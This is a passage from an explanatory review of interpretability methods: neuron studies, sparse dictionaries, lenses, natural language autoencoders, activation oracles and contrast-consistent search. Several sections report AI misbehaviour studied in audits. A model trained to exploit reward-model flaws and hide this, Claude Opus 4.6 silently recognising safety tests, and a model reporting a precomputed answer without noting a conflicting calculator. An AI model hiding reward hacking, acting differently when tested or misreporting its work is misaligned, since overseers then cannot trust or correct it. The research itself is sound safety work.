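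They then asked how many different functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into modes by these connections rather than by the topic of the text. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

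Any clustering method can produce a few tidy groups, so a small number of modes supports treating neurons as features only if other directions do worse. The study therefore uses random directions as a baseline.

Next, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
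- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write new text, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

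The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a vague description such as "places in the American West" might do as well as an accurate one. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation test is stricter, since it checks whether the description can be used to predict where within a passage the neuron is active and how strongly, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by reporting that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Writing new text complements both tests well, because it checks the description on inputs that nobody used to produce it.

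The pruning result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no router and use all their neurons for every token. The share of neurons needed fell with size in every dense family, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number needed rose:

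| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token for the one layer they covered, though their reconstructions left out up to 35% of the variance. Neurons describe a multi-layer perceptron's computation exactly, but describing it for a single token can take a very large number of them.

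The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that works on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, which is still low compared with the dense Gemma models.

An expert's neurons may look selective partly because they receive only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

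### What a neuron writes

Most of the older work described a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap, in a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from these inputs, but in both cases it adds the same thing, a push towards "John". That name doesn't appear in the existing automated description of when the neuron activates.

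The formula for a gated neuron explains the discrepancy. Many unrelated inputs can open the gate, but the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of w. Some of the consistency on the output side therefore follows from the formula, and the real test is whether w itself combines unrelated concepts. Suppose w were the sum of a direction for cats and a direction for cars. The neuron would add both whenever its activation was positive, and on a text about cats other neurons would have to cancel the car part. If networks spread each feature over many neurons and reuse each neuron for many features, such mixtures should be common.

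Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The lens outputs tokens, so it may miss a part of w that corresponds to no word. The result is strong evidence that neurons don't often mix nameable concepts, but weaker evidence about anything else they might add.

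They also tested the other two reasons for abandoning neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so neurons in different layers are more comparable than researchers had feared. They confirmed the old observation that facts are distributed over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still be readable from neurons.

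A neuron that adds a fixed vector in certain contexts can serve as a ready-made detector or steering vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried both uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that most activated them, their automated descriptions and the lens's readings of their outputs. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

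This pattern fits the John neuron. A detector depends on what activates a neuron, which can be a mix of unrelated inputs, whereas steering uses only the vector the neuron writes. An output-based description therefore cannot replace an input-based one for every purpose. For example, anyone using the John neuron to find discussions of password cracking would also get many passages of scripture.

### Is there still evidence for superposition?

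Some recent results, however, suggest that individual neurons are not the features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot test on 100 randomly chosen neurons of an image network. For each neuron, the researchers generated four images intended to show what it responds to, and GPT-5.4 rated how clear the shared concept was on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.24, and only 28% of the neurons counted as successes. Different methods of producing images also gave inconsistent accounts of what the same neuron responds to. The paper treats this as suggestive of superposition.

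This test is suggestive at most. A neuron can score badly because it mixes unrelated factors, but also because it detects something that four images don't convey or because the image generator works poorly. Cammarata attributed the old results on InceptionV1 partly to weak tools that made its late layers look incoherent, and this test can't rule out the same problem.

Superposition may also be present in one part of a transformer and absent from another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of models trained close to their capacity, but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. When a method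 called VPD broke down a model's multi-layer perceptrons into subcomponents, it found fewer active subcomponents than there were neurons. If there were superposition among the neurons, we would expect more.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so their outputs would overlap even if every neuron had exactly one clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream therefore still have a purpose despite the neuron studies. They try to separate contributions that earlier layers have added together. Reading the neurons one by one avoids the need for this separation only for the contributions of the multi-layer perceptrons, and attention heads also write to the stream.

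### The critics

*Media Monitor*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata's essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the larger picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

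These comments date from October 2026, before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their results. Potts's complaint about a hunch is weaker now that there are measurements, at least for the claim that many neurons have a main function. Such measurements do less to answer Hilton's objection, because naming the parts of a network is a small part of understanding it. Two neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain about 205 million pairs of neurons that could interact, and describing each neuron doesn't show which of these interactions matter or what they do together. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since they are percentages of different things.

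Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should be judged by how well they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where unexpected and harmful behaviour is most likely. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on unusual inputs: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It also suggests that we should learn more about the model's behaviour from the explanation than from reading the prompt.

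This is a serious gap in the evidence for descriptions. A neuron that responds to Colorado in ordinary text might respond to something else in a jailbreak, and a comparison with random passages wouldn't reveal the difference. The text that agents wrote to activate neurons goes beyond the corpus, but it only tests what the description already suggests. A better test would start from unusual prompts and check whether the descriptions predict which neurons become active.

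### If neurons are enough

Neurons are practical candidates for unknown features because a researcher can examine them without training a dictionary, choosing the number of latents or dealing with dead latents. Arora and colleagues add that a learned dictionary leaves an unexplained error in every activation, and that its latents can themselves be polysemantic. Keeping a dictionary up to date while a model is still training also takes a lot of compute, whereas the neurons are available at every stage.

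The work shifts to naming and validating the neurons. Counting both poles of each neuron, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has 917,504 candidates, nearly as many as the smallest of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Each candidate needs a description of what activates it and of what it writes, and each description needs a test that a wrong one would fail. The list would omit any property that the network represents only through a combination of neurons, such as the language of the text in the two-neuron layer, so finding such a property would still require some kind of search for directions.

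## How does something found without labels get a meaning?

A dictionary can have 34 million latents, far too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have language models do most of the naming. The models can work from the inputs that activate a latent, from the latent's effect on the output, or from the activation itself.

### Labels from examples

Automated labelling starts by running the network on a large body of text and recording how active the unit is on each token. A language model reads the passages where the unit was most active, often alongside passages where it was inactive, and proposes a description that fits only the first group. Another model then gets the description and some new passages, without the activations, and predicts where the unit will be active. The passages have to be new because a description could fit the old ones just by listing what was in them.

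Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have the second model predict how strong the activation is. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A simpler test asks only whether each passage fits the description. Here are invented results for a latent that responds to chess and nothing else, with 50 passages of each kind:

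| Label | Active passages accepted | Random inactive passages accepted | Inactive passages on other games accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Games and sport" | 49 | 2 | 47 |
| "Chess" | 46 | 0 | 1 |

When the inactive passages are random, the broad label is right (49 + 48)/100 = 97% of the time and the specific label (46 + 50)/100 = 96%. The worse label scores higher because random text is as easy a test here as it was for the Colorado neuron. When the inactive passages are about other games, the broad label falls to 52% and the specific label only to 95%.

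Even a label that scores 97% can be useless in practice. If the latent is active in one passage out of a thousand, a label that wrongly matches 4% of the others gives about 40 false alarms for every hit.

A label can also be too narrow, since the strongest examples may not represent the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues show the units that were active when a model assumed that its user was male. Two of these units had labels about the names Jeff and Luis, but the user had asked about hormonal imbalances and mentioned neither name. The labels may well be right about the strongest activations, but they don't describe what the units were responding to in this case.

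*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports a test that runs in the opposite direction, from labels to texts. It uses texts written to fit the labels of ten latents in a Gemma 2 model. If the labels were accurate, each latent should be more active on its own texts than on others. When a text that fitted the label was compared with one that didn't, the latent was more active on the fitting text about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ten latents are a small sample, and the texts may fit the labels imperfectly, but the result suggests that a label can summarize known examples well and still be poor at predicting which new texts will activate the latent.

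### Readouts into the model's vocabulary

A unit's effect on the output offers a different route to a name. At the last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens does the same with the stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains this as asking which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Its example is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A good readout from a middle layer would be "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

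The method assumes that a concept has the same direction in the layer being read as at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews evidence against this: the readouts favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by predicting the final output. But this training favours corrections that jump ahead to the answer, so the lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step.

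Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It corrects for what later layers do by measuring it. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here gives the change in each number of the final activation per unit change in each number at layer ℓ. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts, over token positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

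J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Suppose a stream has only two numbers, the later layers add the first number to the second, and the output matrix scores "spider" by the second number alone. The later layers will turn an activation of (1, 0) into (1, 1), which raises the score of "spider" from 0 to 1. Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens applies the output matrix directly to (1, 0) and gives "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens first multiplies (1, 0) by the Jacobian, whose rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The result is (1, 1), so the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 1.

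The averaging separates a general tendency to bring up a concept from the concept's use in a particular prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. The lens therefore supplies a dictionary of directions that already have names, and researchers can steer with them. But each name is a single token, and Barez and colleagues point out that a model may split a word such as "photoperiodism" into several. They also note that the readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

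Two refinements from 2026 address noise in the Jacobians. *R-lens* computes them in a simplified version of the network that treats some nonlinear parts as constant, much as Arora and colleagues did to find small circuits. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions for such intermediate concepts usually damaged the model's answers more than removing the J-lens ones, so the R-lens was picking up directions the model used. Readouts didn't improve in the smallest models. In a small test on GPT-2, *J-Lens* found that the original J-lens did worse than the logit lens.

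The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. It shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. However, the filter could hide unfamiliar features, because a feature that no word describes well would probably produce tokens that look spurious.

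### Natural language autoencoders

A lens returns a list of words without showing how they relate. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces paragraphs instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes an autoencoder whose hidden layer is English text.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with one placeholder token, and the activation h, suitably scaled, takes the place of that token's usual vector. It then writes a text z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

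FVE = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and a perfect copy gives 1.

Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

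Both parts then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from the verbalizer's texts. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because choosing words is a discrete step with no gradient to follow, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes texts, each text receives a reward of −|h − ĥ|², and training makes high-reward texts more likely. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its earlier way of writing. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

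The training objective doesn't require the text to be informative, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured that separately, on five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that training improves the texts but don't show that the texts contain anything that couldn't be learned by reading the input.

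Editing the verbalizer's text gives causal evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the steering worked only about half the time. The researchers also changed "reward" to "penalty" in texts about a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence, because the edit didn't mention the numbers that it made more likely.

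### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before "vodka", the only word in the prompt that might have hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They found such examples in the data. Asking the model specific questions about its activations would probably not have revealed this, since nobody knew to ask about the user's native language.

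In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis with sparse autoencoders supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined whether the model recognises safety tests without mentioning it. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the text generated for any of those tokens referred to a test. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was under 1% in real conversations.

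Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. With 50 chances per transcript, an error rate of only 0.35% per text would wrongly flag 16% of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least there. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of a model with knowledge of these benchmarks, so it might recognise a test from traces of the input even if the original model did not. Their experiments support the comparisons. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised the percentage and steering it away lowered it, while more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

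The auditing benchmark tested whether an AI agent could discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. The flaws came from an invented Oxford study in its training data. The agent questioned the model and had to work out why it had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, agents with the new tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders.

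This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The layer also mattered, since results from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the network never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the pretraining data, they found the invented study so easily that the texts gave no benefit.

The verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so it may have learned about the study from its own weights rather than from the activations it was reading. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge belongs to the target either way, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the verbalizer might infer more than the activation contains, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a statement. They add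 that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. The method is also slow because it generates about 500 tokens of text per activation.

### Why a text that rebuilds the activation need not be true

The verbalizer's texts often contain false details, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the input. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. Imagine a verbalizer that is always right, and alter it so that it writes "Italy" for "Japan" and "Japan" for "Italy". If the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading, every reconstruction stays the same. The same holds for any reversible rewriting π of the texts, because

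π⁻¹(π(z)) = z.

The error can therefore determine the texts only up to a recoding, because the same information written in a different code would give the same error. Squires and Ravikumar could treat relabelling as trivial when they asked whether a search recovers the right concepts, but here the aim is to get the labels right. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting favour the ordinary meanings of words.

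A 2026 post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It trained one autoencoder on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what share of the claims were true of the input text.

| Summaries for the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
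|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two ended with almost equally good reconstructions, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were false. In the normal version, training for reconstruction made the text less accurate.

Part of the explanation is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and a version trained only on the paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also carry information, as when a text about wheat leads to a false statement about barley. In another experiment, every summary initially ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. This sentence was the same for every input, so it didn't help the reconstructor, and training removed it within 100 steps. Training for reconstruction therefore removes uninformative text, but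 it doesn't penalize false claims that are informative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes hardly hurt reconstruction, which is good evidence against a code in the wording or the order. They don't exclude a false theme, because a theme such as barley would survive translation.

The post reports better results for Claude Opus 4.6, with claim accuracy of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. All these figures compare claims with the input, because that is all a judge can check. Claims about the model's reasoning could be more or less reliable. Anthropic's researchers read the texts for themes, trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens, and look for confirmation by other methods. These practices are sensible,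 though a systematic error could also recur across neighbouring tokens.

### Answering questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an oracle revealed that a model was playing a word game and that its secret word was "tree". MATS, a research training programme, reports that the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods with access to the model's internals on all four main tasks.

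The way activation oracles are trained explains much of their strength and their main weakness. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 600,000 of about a million training examples require the oracle to produce words that come before or after the activation's position. An oracle can therefore guess the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that guess, much as anyone who had read the prompt could. A companion paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many apparent successes to this. It also reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for detail. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better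 unsupervised task.

Predictive concept decoders make the answers easier to check. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder reduces each activation to 16 active units out of 32,768. The decoder, a language model, receives only those units and learns first to predict the text that follows, then to answer questions. A researcher can trace each answer to a few units with automated labels. In one example, a model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety. The decoder cited legal liability instead, and units with labels about liability were active.

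Huang and colleagues found that these units scored higher than sparse autoencoders' latents on automated labelling when training used fewer than 36 million tokens. With more data, autoencoders with 50 active latents overtook them. The units had a clearer advantage in question answering, where replacing the trained encoder with a fixed autoencoder gave poor results.

Both tools are trained on large collections of activations, and Balasubramanian and Feizi asked whether they reveal anything that searching such a collection wouldn't. Their search method requires no training. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text around each activation, and gave an AI agent tools to search them. The agent retrieves the activations nearest to the target activation, reads their texts and guesses a theme. It then averages the matching activations into a direction, removes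 that direction from the target and searches again with the remainder.

On passages from Wikipedia and summaries of US bills, the agent's lists covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the main content as those of its rivals. These are the other results, all on versions of Gemma 2 9B:

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Activation oracle | Retrieval agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a secret word, or one close to it | 51% | 80% | 73% |
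| Finding which gender the model assumes | 72% | 91% | 94% |
| Telling texts with a given concept from all others | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Telling them from closely related texts only | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

In the last two rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For these rows and for gender, the agent wrote its own contrasting examples and subtracted their averages, so the method was a labelled probe with an automated labeller. Its success there is weak evidence that it can name unknown features. The secret words are a fairer test, and on them a single search nearly matched the oracle. For the bills, the researchers had to add legal documents after the first collection proved inadequate. Researchers can easily extend a database this way, which is impossible with a finished autoencoder, but someone first has to notice what is missing.

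### Concepts without words

All these naming methods are limited to concepts they can already express. A lens is limited to the model's tokens, the retrieval agent to the themes it recognises in stored text, and the others to what a language model can write. If a network tracks something that has no word, these methods will return the closest concept that has one.

The transformer that learned modular addition offers a possible example. Suppose one of its units follows a wave that peaks five times as the total goes from 0 to 113. Its strongest examples would be sums with totals near 0, 23, 45, 68 and 90. A labelling model might well write "addition problems", which is true of every example and would score perfectly in a test against random prose. The test would show that the label is useless only if it included sums with totals between the peaks.

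Fluent language models can find a common thread in almost any set of passages, and even units of random networks can earn good labels. A low score is in some ways more informative than a high one. The unit may be noise, or nobody may have the right word for it yet. The same two explanations are possible for the 20–40% of the variance that natural language autoencoders leave unexplained. Telling them apart requires changing the unit and checking whether the network's behavior changes in a consistent way.

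## Can a concept be found from the rules it must obey?

In an unlabelled search, researchers find a direction first and work out its meaning later. If a concept obeys strict rules, they can instead start with the concept and look for something in the network that obeys the same rules. Truth is one such concept, because a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

Hänni and five colleagues set out this idea as a general method in 2023. A researcher lists the relations that a concept or group of concepts satisfies, writes a loss that is small when those relations hold, and searches the network for the features with the lowest loss. One of their examples is a model that assigns utilities to outcomes. Nobody could label those utilities without already knowing them, but a researcher could search for a feature that obeys the rules utilities must obey.

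### Electrons, charge and feathers

The method resembles Ramsification, in which philosophers define the new terms of a theory by the role those terms play in it. Hänni illustrates this with a theory of three claims: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who knows about tickling and lightning but has never heard of electrons or charge can give the two unknown words whatever meanings make the claims true as often as possible.

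Strange meanings may satisfy the theory as well as sensible ones. Suppose the theory is true of real electrons and real charge. If "having charge" meant "being an electron or a feather", all three claims would still be true, since feathers tickle too. Hänni proposes considering only features that a trained network has learned. The network presumably learned them because they were useful, so they are less likely to resemble "electron or feather".

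But nobody has a complete list of any network's features. In practice the search covers every direction in some layer, including many the network doesn't use, so the remedy is only partly available.

Labelled probes fit the same scheme, because each label is a condition the feature must meet. A probe may need thousands of labels. Hänni argues that if two or three general rules are enough to pick out a concept from everything the network represents, the concept must be very natural for that network.

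### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method of this kind is slightly older than the general scheme. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, to find out what a model holds true without relying on its answers. They take a yes-no question and write it out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, which gives two activations, x⁺ and x⁻. A probe turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

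[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

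Without the second term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and have a perfect loss.

The last two rows have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. A probe for truth and a probe for falsehood obey the two rules equally well, so we can't tell from the loss which one the search has found. Burns and colleagues suggest settling this with conjunctions. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false. The side where this combined statement falls is therefore the false side. In their experiments, however, they scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels.

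A probe can also get a perfect loss by detecting only whether the text ends in "Yes", not whether it is true, because it then gives 1 for every x⁺ and 0 for every x⁻. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the questions have the answer yes, the two averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting them sets the first number to 0 everywhere and leaves the second unchanged. But if every question had the answer yes, the averages would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and subtracting them would remove the information about truth as well.

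The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with six models of the time, including T5 and GPT-J. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labelled examples gave 83.7%.

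They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this if CCS detected what the model represents as true rather than what it is about to write. But starting the prompt with correct answers affected the models similarly, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped for some reason other than imitating falsehoods.

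### How much the rules contribute

Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the differences between x⁺ and x⁻. This method ignores both rules and only looks for the direction of greatest variance, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS. Both methods' accuracy apparently comes mostly from the pairs of texts, which differ in little besides their truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one term of the loss at a time:

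| Dataset | Both terms | Negation rule only | Confidence term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99% | 70% | 98% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 67% | 94% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 60% | 81% |

The negation rule, which was the main idea, does poorly alone. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, their projections onto it are all close to zero, so every probability is close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1, as the rule requires. The confidence term pushes the search away from these directions and towards those with high variance. CCS therefore behaves much like principal component analysis, and tends to find whichever concept makes the largest difference between the paired activations.

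### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Other concepts can easily satisfy the rules, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved. Take any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Write h = 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

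The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. Ten questions can be assigned answers in 1,024 ways, and all of them have a loss of 0.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Swapping any probe's two probabilities on chosen questions can produce any set of answers without changing the loss, provided the loss uses a version of the confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems don't show that a simple probe could compute all these properties from real activations, or that training would find them; both have to be tested by experiment.

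In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to judge film reviews as positive or negative. Half the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. Principal component analysis and clustering also split the prompts by these words.

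A more realistic version added to each review a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies but didn't include her answer to the question. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted the answer she would give to questions about companies, though the other two methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the test where Alice's opinion was stated, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, without tracking what anyone believes.

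### A repair and its limits

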